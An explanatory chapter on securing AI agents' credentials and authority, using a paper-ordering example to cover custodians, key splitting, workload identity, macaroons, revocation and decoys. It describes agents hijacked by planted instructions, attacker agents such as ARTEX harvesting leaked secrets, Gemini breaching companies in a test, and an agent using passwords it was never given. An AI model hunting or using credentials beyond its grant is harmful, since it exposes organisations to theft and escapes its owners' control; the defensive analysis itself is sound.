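A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the key signed the text. Meunier and Major state that a signature under their proposal does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. Otsuka and colleagues write that a credential can verify what an agent is without guaranteeing what it will do. If the manager tells the agent to "order the usual" and it orders forty boxes, the signature is equally valid whether the agent understood her, misunderstood her or followed a planted instruction.

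The buyer can compare each order with something the agent can't change, such as the stock records. An order for forty boxes when the storeroom is full would stand out. Signed records like those in Ganesan's design also help the company find out afterwards which agent placed an order and under whose mandate. They don't record why the agent placed it, and if the instruction was vague, there may be no clear answer about whether the order was right.

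### Zero-knowledge authorisation

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a buyer might want to prove to a wholesaler that an order is within its spending limit without revealing the limit, because a wholesaler that knew it could raise its prices. Schnorr's protocol is a simple zero-knowledge proof that an agent has the private key. More general methods can prove that secret values satisfy a list of equations, called constraints.

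Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, built a prototype that applies this kind of proof to permissions. The agent reveals its public identifier, a hash of its plan, a one-time number and the time, but keeps its secret key, its permissions and the plan itself private. The proof is meant to show that the agent has the key for its identifier, that the plan matches the hash and that the permissions allow the plan. A gateway, the program that guards the service, checks the proof and rejects any one-time number it has already accepted.

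They ran the prototype 20 times on a desktop computer with a fairly new processor.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Constraints | 531 |
| Preparing the secret values | 62 milliseconds |
| Creating the proof | 352 milliseconds |
| Checking the proof | 309 milliseconds |
| Size of the proof | 805 bytes |

The times include starting Node.js, which runs the programs, so a service that kept it running would probably be faster. Even at these speeds, creating and checking proofs for 200 orders a day would take less than two and a half minutes. A wholesaler with 1,000 such customers would need about 17 hours of processor time a day to check their proofs, which it could spread over several machines. More complicated policies need more constraints and take longer to prove. The researchers tested only one small policy and didn't compare proof systems.

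The prototype's proof has only 531 constraints. The researchers hash the plan with SHA-256, a standard function that normally takes tens of thousands of constraints to calculate inside a proof, so the prototype presumably calculates the hash separately. If so, the proof includes the hash but doesn't show that the plan behind it satisfies the policy.

The published equations also don't tie the agent's permissions to an issuer. A dishonest agent could apparently enter its own spending limit and prove that its order was below that limit. The designers could fix this by requiring the proof to verify an issuer's signature on the limit, which would add constraints.

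The proof system, Groth16, needs a one-time set-up that uses secret random numbers. Anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs, much as the holder of HDCP's secret table could create new devices. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández acknowledge that users have to trust this set-up, that nobody has independently audited the prototype, and that any policy change requires rebuilding the proof system's equations.

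They also stress that a proof of permission doesn't show what the agent does afterward. The buyer's agent could prove that an order for ten boxes is within its limit, and a faulty or hijacked program could then send an order for forty. The wholesaler can prevent this by comparing the order it receives with the one in the proof. When the action takes place on the buyer's own machines, nobody outside can make that comparison, and the researchers think trusted hardware or signed receipts would be needed to show what the agent did.

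## Keeping credentials out of the agent's hands

A security chip can stop a thief from copying a private key, but many services accept only passwords, API keys and bearer tokens, which the caller has to send in full with each request. The buyer's company can have a separate program send the token for account 0417, so that the token never enters the agent's context, logs or notes.

### The agent asks and the custodian acts

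A custodian is a service that holds credentials and uses them on an agent's behalf. To buy ten boxes of paper, the buyer's agent writes the order as usual but puts a reference, such as "wholesaler token", where the token would go. The custodian compares the order with the grant, a record of what the purchasing manager allows. If the grant covers the order, the custodian replaces the reference with the real token, sends the order to the wholesaler and returns the reply to the agent.

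The custodian must restrict where it sends the token. Otherwise, a planted sentence could lead the agent to place an "order" at a stranger's website, and the custodian would send the token there. The custodian should also remove the token from replies, because some services repeat part of a request in their error messages.

In a simple custodian, the grant is a set of rules in a file, and anyone who can edit the file can approve an order. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, describe a custodian that needs the manager's passkey to unlock its credentials. The agent first proposes an operation *o*, which specifies the credential, the service, the contents of the order, an expiry time and how often the custodian may carry it out. The custodian adds a fresh random number *r* and sends both to the manager's phone. If she approves the order on her screen, her passkey signs

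β = H(label, r, H(o))

where the label is a fixed text that ties the signature to this purpose. The same use of the passkey produces a key that unlocks the custodian's encrypted store. Her phone sends the signature and this key to the custodian through a channel that the agent can't read.

The custodian marks *r* as used, repeats the calculation with the order it is about to place and checks the signature. If somebody has changed ten boxes to forty, the hashes differ and the custodian refuses. Otherwise it decrypts its store, places the order and returns only the result. The phone and the custodian must write out each order in the same way before hashing it, and different orders must always produce different text. Otherwise the manager's approval of one order could cover another.

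In a test on one machine, a call through the custodian took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for an ordinary call with a bearer token. The test used a software stand-in for the passkey and left out the time the manager needs to read an order, which would be thousands of times longer. For routine orders, she can sign a standing grant that the custodian may use repeatedly until it expires.

Yu and colleagues compare SUDP with nine other systems. Four are secret stores and proxies, which keep credentials away from the agent to varying degrees but don't tie each use to a person's approval. Five are delegation protocols, which focus on who gave permission and leave the agent with a reusable credential. SUDP does best in the comparison, but its designers chose the criteria, and they have not yet studied how much work the approvals would create in practice.

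### What a hijacked agent or a breached custodian exposes

If an agent never holds its credential, an attacker who hijacks the agent can still do anything the grant allows, but gets no copy of the credential to use after the company stops the agent. A key in a security chip is protected from copying in the same way.

The agent can also pass on whatever the custodian returns, and some replies contain a new credential, such as a password-reset link. Each grant should therefore specify which parts of a reply the agent may see. A hijacked agent can keep proposing orders until the manager approves one by mistake. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that SUDP will carry out a dangerous operation if the user approves it.

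A breach of the custodian is worse, because it holds many credentials. A thief who steals only SUDP's stored file gets encrypted data, because the key that unlocks it comes from the passkey. But the custodian decrypts the whole store each time it places an order, and an intruder inside the running program at that moment can copy every credential. Standing grants give the intruder more time, because the custodian has to keep the unlocking key until they expire. Yu and colleagues suggest running the custodian in hardware that shields its memory.

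A flaw in Azure Cosmos DB, Microsoft's cloud database service, shows how much a single intermediary can expose. According to The Hacker News' *Azure Cosmos DB Flaw Exposed Platform-Wide Key That Could Access Any Database* (2026), researchers at Wiz used a crafted query to run their own code on a gateway that many customers shared. The gateway fetched customers' database keys on demand, using a signing secret that worked for every customer in every region. Microsoft blocked the entry point within 48 hours of Wiz's report in November 2025 and finished the longer-term fix, which removed the platform-wide secret, in July 2026. Microsoft found no sign that anyone besides the researchers had used the flaw.

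### Splitting a key among custodians

A company can reduce this danger by dividing a key so that no single custodian has all of it. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the height at which a line starts, and each custodian gets one other point on the line. Two points determine a line, but one does not. For the private key 7 from the Schnorr example, with arithmetic mod 11, the company might pick the slope 3 at random and calculate

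f(z) = 7 + 3z mod 11

Custodian 1 gets f(1) = 10, custodian 2 gets f(2) = 2 and custodian 3 gets f(3) = 5. Any two of them can recover the key. For example, the first two calculate 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, then divide by 11 and take the remainder, which is the key, 7. A thief with one share learns nothing about the key, because every possible key has a slope that would produce that share.

Suppose that thieves breach each custodian with an independent probability of 1% a year. The chance that they get at least two of the three shares in a year is

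3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03%, and the company can still use its key if one custodian breaks down. But if all three run the same software, one flaw may open all of them, and the chance of that common failure matters far more than the 0.03%.

The complete key is still in one place whenever the custodians reassemble it. Schnorr's protocol lets them avoid this. Suppose that two custodians hold 3 and 4, which add up to the private key 7. They choose the secret random numbers 1 and 3, and multiply 2^1 by 2^3 to get the commitment 16. When the wholesaler sends the challenge 3, each custodian answers with its own part:

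s₁ = 1 + 3 × 3 mod 11 = 10

s₂ = 3 + 3 × 4 mod 11 = 4

The sum is 14, which leaves 3, the same result as with the complete key. Practical protocols add steps to stop a dishonest custodian from choosing its random number after seeing the other's commitment. None of this works for a bearer token, because the wholesaler expects the whole string, so somebody has to assemble it.

A hijacked agent can ask both custodians for their parts of a signature, so each custodian has to check the grant independently. If custodian 2 signs whatever custodian 1 approves, an intruder who controls custodian 1 can get valid signatures without having the whole key.

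### Identity without a stored secret

A custodian has to know which agent is making a request. If the agent proves this with a password, anyone who steals the password can ask the custodian for anything the agent could. Workload identity avoids the password by identifying a program from its code and the machine it runs on. South notes that services often use such an identifier to authenticate agent software.

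SPIFFE is an open standard for workload identity. In a typical set-up, a small helper program runs on every machine and first proves to the company's identity server which machine it is on. On a rented cloud machine, it can present a statement signed by the cloud provider. On the company's own hardware, a security chip can sign a challenge. When the buyer's agent starts, it connects to the helper without a password. The helper uses the operating system to identify the connecting program, the user account it runs under and the software image it started from. Checking a machine or program by such evidence is called attestation. If the evidence matches an entry that an administrator has registered, the agent receives a private key and a short-lived certificate that identifies it as the purchasing agent. The helper replaces both before the certificate expires.

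The agent no longer needs a secret in a file, but the system still relies on trust set up in advance. An administrator gives the identity server the cloud provider's public key, which it uses to check the provider's signature, and a description of the purchasing agent, which it uses to recognise that program. The wholesaler also needs the identity server's public key from a source it trusts. An intruder who can edit the administrator's entries can register his own program as the purchasing agent and receive genuine certificates for it.

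This kind of attestation identifies the software but not what the model has read. An agent that has just read a planted sentence still runs from the same image and gets the same certificate. Other code inside the agent's process can also use the certificate. If all fifty buying processes match one entry, they share one name even though each has its own key, so the administrator has to add something to distinguish them.

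### Delegation with a scope that can only shrink

Once the agent has its own identity, the manager can give it part of her authority without lending it her password. With OAuth token exchange, an internet standard from 2020, the agent can present two tokens to the issuer, one for the manager and one for itself. The issuer returns a new token, which can name both of them, be limited to one service and carry fewer permissions than the manager's. A sub-agent can repeat the exchange, but the issuer must be available each time, and its rules determine whether the permissions shrink.

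A macaroon, a type of token that researchers introduced in 2014, lets the holder narrow its scope without contacting the issuer. The wholesaler creates one from a secret key *k* and an identifier:

t₀ = H(k, id)

To add a restriction c₁, the holder calculates t₁ = H(t₀, c₁) and passes on the identifier, the restriction and t₁, but not t₀. The next holder can add c₂ by calculating t₂ = H(t₁, c₂). The wholesaler knows *k*, so it can repeat every step. It accepts the token only if the last value matches its own result and the request satisfies all the restrictions.

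| Holder | Restriction added | What the holder may do |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing manager (t₀) | None | Everything that account 0417 may do |
| Buying agent (t₁) | Paper only, ten boxes per order, until 6 p.m. | Order and track paper within these limits |
| Delivery sub-agent (t₂) | Tracking only, one named order, for 15 minutes | See where that order is |

The delivery sub-agent would need t₁ to remove its own restriction, and nobody can feasibly calculate t₁ from t₂. Adding a line that permits forty boxes achieves nothing, because the wholesaler would treat it as one more condition. If a planted sentence hijacks the sub-agent, the attacker can track only one order, and only for fifteen minutes. The token is still a bearer token, so anyone who copies it can do the same unless the issuer also ties it to a key.

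Someone first has to choose the right restrictions. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe a system that selects permissions by how closely their meaning matches the task, and note that this choice may depend on a model. Cryptography can stop later holders from widening a scope, but it can't correct one that was too broad from the start.

Shrinking tokens don't limit totals either. If the buying agent gives a copy of its token to each of five sub-agents, all five can order ten boxes at a time until 6 p.m. Bounded Agents, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, therefore keeps a record of the session and its budget. Its guarantee assumes that it decides on requests one at a time, since two orders checked simultaneously might each fit the remaining budget but together exceed it. A permission can also outlast the job it was for. *The Balkanization of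 Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that withdraws an agent's token as soon as the subtask ends.

### The confused deputy

In 1988 the computer scientist Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to the directory where its operator kept billing records. A user who had no permission to change the billing file gave its name as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote the records. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, because it misuses its valid authority on someone else's behalf.

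The wholesaler's selling agent could make the same mistake if it can read every customer's account. The buyer's agent might ask it for a competitor's last invoice, and the database would accept the selling agent's credential. To prevent this, the selling agent should open invoices with a token limited to the requesting customer's account. The database would then refuse to release the competitor's invoice, however persuasive the request. A custodian that serves several companies needs the same rule, or it might use one company's credential for another company's agent.

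In a chain of agents, it is harder to tell whose request an agent is carrying out. Rashidi describes SEAgent, which tracks interactions among agents and tools to stop agents from gaining privileges this way. But limiting authority to the requester's own account does little against a sentence planted in a catalogue, because the manager is allowed to order paper.

### A genuine token from the wrong organisation

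A verifier can also accept a valid credential from somebody who has no right to use it there. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent is an AI agent that helps companies investigate faults in their cloud systems. *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a flaw in the agent's gateway as improper authentication that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network. The gateway reportedly accepted genuine sign-in tokens from organisations other than the one the agent was working for. Such tokens are correctly signed and unexpired, so they would pass a check of validity alone.

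Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 8.6 out of 10. According to the rating, an attacker needed no privileges and no help from a user, and could read confidential information but not change it. On 3 April, the day after Microsoft published the record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation.

The wholesaler would have the same flaw if it accepted any token from an identity service that thousands of companies use. A competitor could sign in with its own account and read the orders of 0417. Besides the signature and expiry time, the wholesaler has to check that it trusts the issuer, that the token was issued for use at the wholesaler, that it belongs to the organisation whose account is being accessed, and that it permits the action. Testing the verifier with only forged and expired tokens would not reveal this flaw, so the tests should also include a genuine token from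 an unrelated company.

### Central issuers and decentralised identifiers

A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that its owner creates and controls with a key pair, without registering with a central identity provider. In AgentDID, the blockchain system that Xu and colleagues propose, each agent has two key pairs. The administrative key controls the agent's public record on the blockchain, and the operational key signs its daily messages. Someone who steals the operational key can pose as the agent but can't take over the identifier, and the owner can use the administrative key to replace the stolen one.

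The identifier shows only that somebody controls the matching key. An issuer has to verify that the agent belongs to the paper buyer and sign a credential confirming it. After a challenge and response, the wholesaler checks that each credential comes from an issuer on its own trusted list. AgentDID therefore still depends on issuers. A dishonest issuer could certify an impostor, as the intruder at DigiNotar did, but the issuer couldn't change which key belongs to an existing identifier.

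| Step in AgentDID | Average time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Registering an identifier | 15.37 seconds | $0.88 |
| Authenticating an agent | About 6.5 seconds | Not reported |
| Authentication and two tests of the agent's state | About 13.5 seconds | Not reported |

Xu and colleagues ran these trials on a test network and estimated the cost from average Ethereum prices in the year to November 2025. If network fees rose tenfold, registration would cost nearly $9. Most of the authentication time is spent waiting for the blockchain. The total stayed at about 13.5 seconds as the number of pairs of agents authenticating simultaneously rose from one to 50, but 50 pairs is a small test for a system meant for millions of agents. At 200 orders a day, a full check before each order would add 45 minutes of waiting. If the certificate came from a central issuer, the wholesaler could check the signature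 on its own computer almost instantly.

In one of the two tests, the agent must complete a small task with its tools. In the other, the agent signs a hash of the conversation so far, and the verifier compares that hash with its own. Xu and colleagues argue that anyone would have to forge a signature to pass this second test with a false hash. But an attacker who controls the agent can use its signing key to sign the hash of any text. The test can detect that an agent has lost part of the conversation, but it is weak evidence that the agent is honest.

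The paper buyer deals with a few wholesalers it already knows, so a central issuer is probably simpler and faster. DIDs may be more useful to agents whose owners don't share an issuer.

### What the agent protocols require

MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools, originally had no authentication. South reported in October 2025 that its developers had settled on OAuth 2.1, which requires PKCE, a step that stops a thief from exchanging an intercepted authorisation code for a token. The MCP specification also recommended that tool servers leave sign-in and permission decisions to a separate authorisation server. It did not yet define how a tool server should authenticate to the service behind it, such as a customer database, so developers often wrote their own solutions. A tool server that uses one powerful credential for all its users can easily become a confused deputy, a program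 tricked into misusing its authority.

A2A is a protocol for communication between agents. Zhou and Zhang write that MCP and A2A standardise broad categories of permission and how the two ends of a connection authenticate. A token might let its holder place any order, whether for ten boxes to the usual address or forty to a stranger. The company has to add limits on quantity and address itself, for example through a custodian.

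Authentication also doesn't verify what an agent claims it can do. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis by the security company Trustwave, which showed that a malicious agent could win most of the tasks in a group without faking its identity, just by how it described its abilities on its A2A "agent card".

The IETF's Web Bot Auth draft does not cover permissions. NIST's guidelines are for human users, so a company that applies them to agents has to adapt them.

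### Adoption in 2026

Postman, which sells tools for building APIs, surveyed nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives. Help Net Security's *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* reports that about a third of the companies give each agent its own identity, while three in ten respondents let agents use the same credentials as any other program. About four in ten hadn't worked out how to handle agents' credentials and identity. Fewer than a quarter keep a list of their agents, and 9% have a process for retiring one.

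Companies that design their APIs before the surrounding software were more likely to give every agent an identity. Yet 43.2% of them also let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of other companies. They run many more agents, which could explain the difference. Their respondents also included more executives and directors, who may not know what their teams do.

The password manager company 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in May and June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, 40% of the developers give agents persistent access to systems and secrets, and about a quarter write credentials directly into scripts or configuration files. The survey also found that 47% had seen an agent take an unintended action after following instructions hidden in a web page, document, e-mail or tool output.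 1Password is building a service that issues credentials to agents, so it benefits from alarming figures. But both surveys may understate how often credentials are shared, since respondents can report only the sharing they know about.

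## Expiry, revocation and recovery after a leak

Credentials that developers write into scripts sometimes end up in public code. The owner then has to revoke them before someone else finds and uses them, and attackers can now search with AI agents.

### Minutes to abuse, years to cancel

In November 2026 Microsoft disclosed that an attacker's agent had searched public code on GitHub, found a client secret (in effect a program's password) and used it to sign in to an organisation's cloud account. Five minutes after starting the search, the agent was taking data from Azure Key Vault, a Microsoft service for storing keys and passwords. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, which gives GitGuardian's view of the case, adds that a batch of requests failed because they used the wrong version of the service's interface, and that the agent succeeded with the right version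 about 28 seconds later.

This agent seems likely to have run on ARTEX, the framework that Storm-0940 used in the ConnectWise attack, but accounts differ. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers using ARTEX to search GitHub for this kind of secret. Help Net Security counts the five-minute case as part of that campaign, whereas Cybersecurity360, an Italian news site, says that Microsoft attributes it to agentic software in general. The victim would probably have had no more time if the attacker had used another framework. GitGuardian has catalogued about 45 of them, counting variants.

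Infobae rightly notes that five minutes is one observed case, not an average. The measurement also started when the agent began searching, so it doesn't show how long the secret had been public.

Owners are much slower. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested the leaked secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. If owners had cancelled them at a steady rate over about three and a half years, the half-life of a leaked secret would be

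3.5 × ln 2 / ln(1/0.64) ≈ 5.4 years

The true rate is probably not steady, because owners may act within days if they notice a leak and never act if they don't. Some of the surviving keys may not give access to anything valuable, but an agent can try them all with little effort.

GitGuardian's researchers also tested how well an agent finds secrets. They gave a version of ARTEX with no secret scanner a simulated repository containing nine planted credentials. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of them with search commands that developers use every day. It began looking within 13 seconds, even when the instructions asked only for a review of the repository's security. One of the eight was a key that the researchers had removed in the next commit, which the agent could still find because Git keeps every earlier version of a file.

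The model declined to use the credentials, so the test covers only discovery. Google's Gemini went further in a May 2026 security test described in SC Media's *Gemini hacked three companies* (2026), breaking into three real companies. In two cases it used a working credential from a public repository, and in the third it guessed a password.

### How much a short lifetime helps

An expiry date works even if nobody notices the leak. Suppose that a token lasts *L* minutes, that a thief steals it at a random moment and that he needs *a* minutes before he can abuse it. The token's remaining life is equally likely to be anything between zero and *L*, so the share of thefts in which he can use it is

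U = 1 − a/L

or zero if *a* is at least *L*. The table uses the five minutes from Microsoft's case and two figures from the security company CrowdStrike. Digital Watch's *CrowdStrike warns of faster AI driven threats* gives 29 minutes as the average "breakout" time for criminal groups in 2025, and 27 seconds as the fastest. Breakout time measures how soon an intruder moves from the first system to another, so it is only a rough guide to how soon a thief could use a token.

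| Token lifetime | Usable share if abuse takes 27 seconds | 5 minutes | 29 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 99% | 92% | 52% |
| 10 minutes | 96% | 50% | None |
| 5 minutes | 91% | None | None |

Shorter lifetimes also give a successful thief less time to use the token. Averaged over all thefts, his usable time is (L − a)²/(2L). With *a* at five minutes, this is about 25 minutes for an hour-long token and 75 seconds for a ten-minute one. The thief can still use the ten-minute token in half of thefts, but usually only very briefly.

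The moment of theft isn't always random. A thief who searches last month's log will find nearly all the tokens expired, but one who intercepts each token as the issuer sends it gets the full lifetime. The formula is also no reassurance about a client secret that lasts two years, since five minutes is a negligible part of that.

### Thieves who keep receiving new tokens

Access tokens that expire after ten minutes would not have stopped the agent in Microsoft's case. The agent had the client secret, which a program exchanges for access tokens, so it could have requested a new token whenever one expired.

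Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an intrusion by the group Storm-3168. The attacker controlled two application identities, and Microsoft saw five tokens issued to one of them. The attacker used four for deletions and the fifth to list storage accounts and collect their keys. The main destruction took about seven minutes, during which the attacker tried to delete storage accounts more than 100 times and mostly succeeded. The client secret for one identity had appeared in a public GitHub issue, although Microsoft could not confirm that the attacker got it there. Locks on some resources prevented further damage, and attempts to delete databases failed because the attacker used an unsupported version of the interface.

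The same problem arises if a thief takes over the buyer's agent. The issuer keeps sending new tokens to the agent, and the thief uses them there. With ten-minute tokens, a thief who controls the agent for three days has access for those three days, plus at most ten minutes after the company removes him. Binding the tokens to a key doesn't help, because the thief can make the agent sign with that key.

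Renewal therefore has to depend on something the thief doesn't control. The manager could approve the agent's mandate each morning with her passkey, but she would refuse only if she knew something was wrong. Once she knows, the company can stop the process and start a clean copy with a new key. Somebody should check the old agent's notes before the new copy gets them, because an instruction planted in the memory file would hijack the new copy too.

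### Lists, online checks and automatic expiry

Revocation means declaring a credential invalid before it expires, and the wholesaler has to find out. With a revocation list, the issuer publishes the serial numbers of cancelled certificates, perhaps once a day, and the wholesaler downloads them. Looking up a number takes almost no time, and the wholesaler can keep checking certificates if the issuer goes offline for an hour. But a thief can use a cancelled certificate until the next download, which is 12 hours away on average with daily updates.

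With an online check, the wholesaler asks the issuer about the credential as each order arrives, so a cancellation takes effect immediately. If a check takes 50 milliseconds, checking the buyer's 200 daily orders adds ten seconds in total. Outages are a bigger problem. If the issuer is offline 0.1% of the time, a wholesaler that rejects any order it can't check will turn away about 73 of the buyer's 73,000 orders a year, probably within a few hours of downtime.

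A lenient wholesaler would accept those orders unchecked. Many web browsers took this approach to certificates. A thief who could intercept a connection could also block the issuer's answer, so the check was nearly useless against him. An online check can also reveal to the issuer which websites a person visits. Partly for this reason, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues a large share of the web's certificates, ended its online checks in 2025 and now relies on lists.

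The issuer can avoid both methods by giving out short-lived credentials and refusing to renew a cancelled one. The wholesaler then only has to check each credential's expiry time, but the agents depend on the issuer all day. If an agent renews halfway through each token's life, a 24-hour token lets it keep working through a 12-hour outage at the issuer, while a ten-minute token covers only a five-minute outage. For 1,000 agents, shortening the token's life from 24 hours to ten minutes also raises renewals from 2,000 to 288,000 a day.

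The paper buyer and wholesaler could reasonably use hour-long tokens for ordinary orders and add an online check for large ones. An outage would then delay only the large orders.

Faster cancellation helps only after someone discovers the theft. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes a case from the security company Barracuda in which an intrusion began with an unused cloud key and spread to about ten cloud accounts over 44 hours before anyone detected it. Replacing a daily revocation list with an online check would have saved at most one day after detection.

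### Shorter lives for web certificates

Website certificates are also getting shorter lives. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate issuers agree on common rules, voted to reduce the maximum lifetime in stages.

| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | Yearly renewals for 1,000 certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | About 920 |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | About 1,830 |
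| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 3,650 |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | About 7,770 |

With a 47-day limit, a thief who needs only five minutes could still use almost every key he stole. The shorter limit helps more with problems that go unnoticed for a long time, such as a key on a forgotten server or a false certificate that nobody has found. It also makes manual renewal impractical. If staff missed 1% of renewals, 1,000 certificates would cause about nine outages a year under the old limit and 78 under the 47-day limit.

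Companies will therefore have to automate renewal, which will also let them replace all their certificates quickly after a leak. Microsoft lacked such automation for the signing key that Storm-0558 used. The Forum's limits apply only to certificates that browsers accept from public issuers. A company that issues certificates to its own agents can make those certificates expire after an hour.

### Replacing a leaked credential

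A secret deleted from public code still works, and other people may already have copied it. The owner has to rotate the secret, which means creating a new one, giving it to every program that needs it and cancelling the old one. In routine rotation, the verifier accepts both secrets for a while so that no program stops working, but after a leak this also lets a thief keep using the old secret during that time.

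Some owners wait for proof of abuse before accepting the interruption of rotating a leaked token. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that Microsoft and GitGuardian advise against waiting, and a rough calculation supports them. If an emergency rotation costs the paper buyer $500 in lost work and an abused token would cost it $100,000, rotating is worthwhile whenever the chance of abuse exceeds 0.5%. The chance is surely higher than that for a token that has appeared in a public repository.

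Failing to replace even one leaked secret can undo a recovery. In May 2026 somebody used stolen secrets from Microsoft's automated build system on GitHub to publish malicious software packages. The packages were soon removed, but according to TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026), Microsoft apparently never replaced the secrets. A month later, apparently the same attacker used them to plant malware in 73 of Microsoft's repositories. This account comes from outside researchers. Microsoft confirmed only that it had removed repositories while it investigated potentially malicious content.

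The owner also has to look for anything the thief created while the old credential worked, such as the extra credentials that Storm-0940 planted in the ConnectWise attack. GitGuardian recommends checking before rotation which programs depend on the credential, and checking afterwards whether the compromised identity added any keys, accounts or roles.

### Protecting earlier and later messages

A new credential stops the thief from logging in but doesn't protect messages he has already recorded. Forward secrecy means that a later theft does not expose earlier messages. GSM phones lacked it, so an agency with a SIM card's key could decrypt calls it had recorded earlier.

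Suppose that the buyer's agent and the wholesaler's agent encrypt a message with a shared key k₁. Afterwards, each calculates

k₂ = H(k₁)

and deletes k₁. They repeat this after every message. A thief who steals k₅ can't calculate k₄, because H is infeasible to reverse, so the first four messages stay secret. This works only if both agents really delete the old keys. If a backup contains k₁, a thief who finds it can calculate the whole series.

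The thief with k₅ can also calculate k₆ and every key after it, just as the agents do. To shut him out, the agents need new random numbers that he doesn't know. Regaining a secure state after a theft is called post-compromise security.

With the small numbers from the Schnorr example (p = 23 and g = 2), the buyer's agent picks 6 and sends 2^6 mod 23 = 18. The wholesaler's agent picks 9 and sends 2^9 mod 23 = 6. Each raises the number it received to its own secret power:

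6^6 mod 23 = 12 = 18^9 mod 23

Both agents now have the number 12 without having sent it, and they calculate the next key as k₆ = H(k₅, 12). A thief who has k₅ and listens to the exchange sees only 18 and 6. With numbers of realistic size, he can't work out the shared number from these, so he can't read the next message. This exchange, named after Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, also provides forward secrecy if the agents delete their secret numbers afterwards.

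The repair fails if the thief tampers with messages as well as reading them. Since he has k₅, he can pose as each agent to the other and substitute his own numbers. The agents can prevent this by signing the numbers with identity keys that he hasn't stolen. The repair also fails if he still controls one of the machines, because he can read the new secret number as the agent picks it.

The current version of TLS, 1.3, normally performs such an exchange at the start of each connection. The messaging app Signal repeats it as people reply to each other and uses a hash step for the messages in between. Messaging Layer Security, an internet standard from 2023, arranges the members of a group in a tree. In good conditions, a member of a group of 1,000 agents can then renew its keys with about ten encrypted values, because 2^10 is just over 1,000, instead of contacting the other 999 members separately.

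### Decoy credentials

Since recovery can't begin before detection, an owner may want to give thieves something to trip over. A decoy credential looks genuine but opens nothing, and any attempt to use it sets off an alarm. If the buyer's company leaves *d* decoys among *g* genuine credentials, and a thief tries them in random order, the average number of genuine ones he uses before the first alarm is

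g / (d + 1)

An attacker who steals eight genuine credentials and one decoy uses four genuine ones on average before trying the decoy and setting off the alarm. With seven decoys, the average falls to one. The alarm has to revoke the credentials automatically, because a person who reads the message ten minutes later may be too late.

Few people have an innocent reason to use a decoy password, so false alarms should be rare, though the company's own agents could cause some. For example, the buyer's agent might try a decoy password it finds while searching for a delivery date. There would be no thief, but the company would learn that its agent uses passwords it was never given.

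Decoys are well suited to defending against current attacking agents. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which says that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and interact with almost everything they find. Microsoft reports that decoys reduced the attack traffic reaching real systems. According to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖”*, a Japanese summary of Microsoft's analysis, defenders can also plant false evidence that an agent has reached its goal, so that it stops.

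Amazon's cloud division ran decoys between 3 October and 5 November 2026 that imitated the services through which programs use language models. Attackers' ARTEX agents sent these decoys requests that contained the agents' own campaign records. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* reports that in the most significant campaign, the agents stole keys to AI models and used those models to search for more keys.

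This advantage may not last. Google's researchers expect stealthier autonomous attacks within three to six months, and an agent that tests credentials more selectively would set off fewer alarms. Microsoft has a commercial interest in decoys because it sells tools for them, but a decoy costs so little that even a modest benefit would justify it.

### Public logs of certificates

A thief who controls an issuer can issue himself a new certificate without touching any decoy. After the DigiNotar break-in, engineers at Google developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record newly issued web certificates. Chrome and Safari reject a certificate from a public issuer unless it comes with signed promises from log operators to include it. A website's owner can watch the logs for certificates issued for the site. With these logs, Google could have found the false google.com certificate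 within about a day instead of around seven weeks.

A log's operator has to prove that no entry has been quietly removed. The log hashes each certificate, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. That last hash depends on every certificate, so changing or removing an entry later would alter it. Proving that one certificate is in a log of a billion takes only about 30 hashes, since 2^30 is roughly a billion.

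The logs help only if somebody reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian issuer, created 12 certificates without Cloudflare's authorisation for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public service for looking up website names. The certificates were visible in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025 and admitted that its monitoring should have caught them.

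The same idea would work for agents. The paper buyer could watch a log for unexpected certificates for account 0417, and the wholesaler could refuse any certificate that wasn't in it. However, competitors could use the log to see who buys from the wholesaler. Publishing a hash of the account number wouldn't hide it, because anyone could hash all 10,000 four-digit numbers and compare the results.

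### Enrolling an agent again

An agent can usually obtain a new key by signing the request with its old one. It can't do this if a disk failure has destroyed the old key. A thief who has copied the key can also sign a request, so the signature no longer shows who sent it, and the thief may lock out the genuine agent by requesting a new key first.

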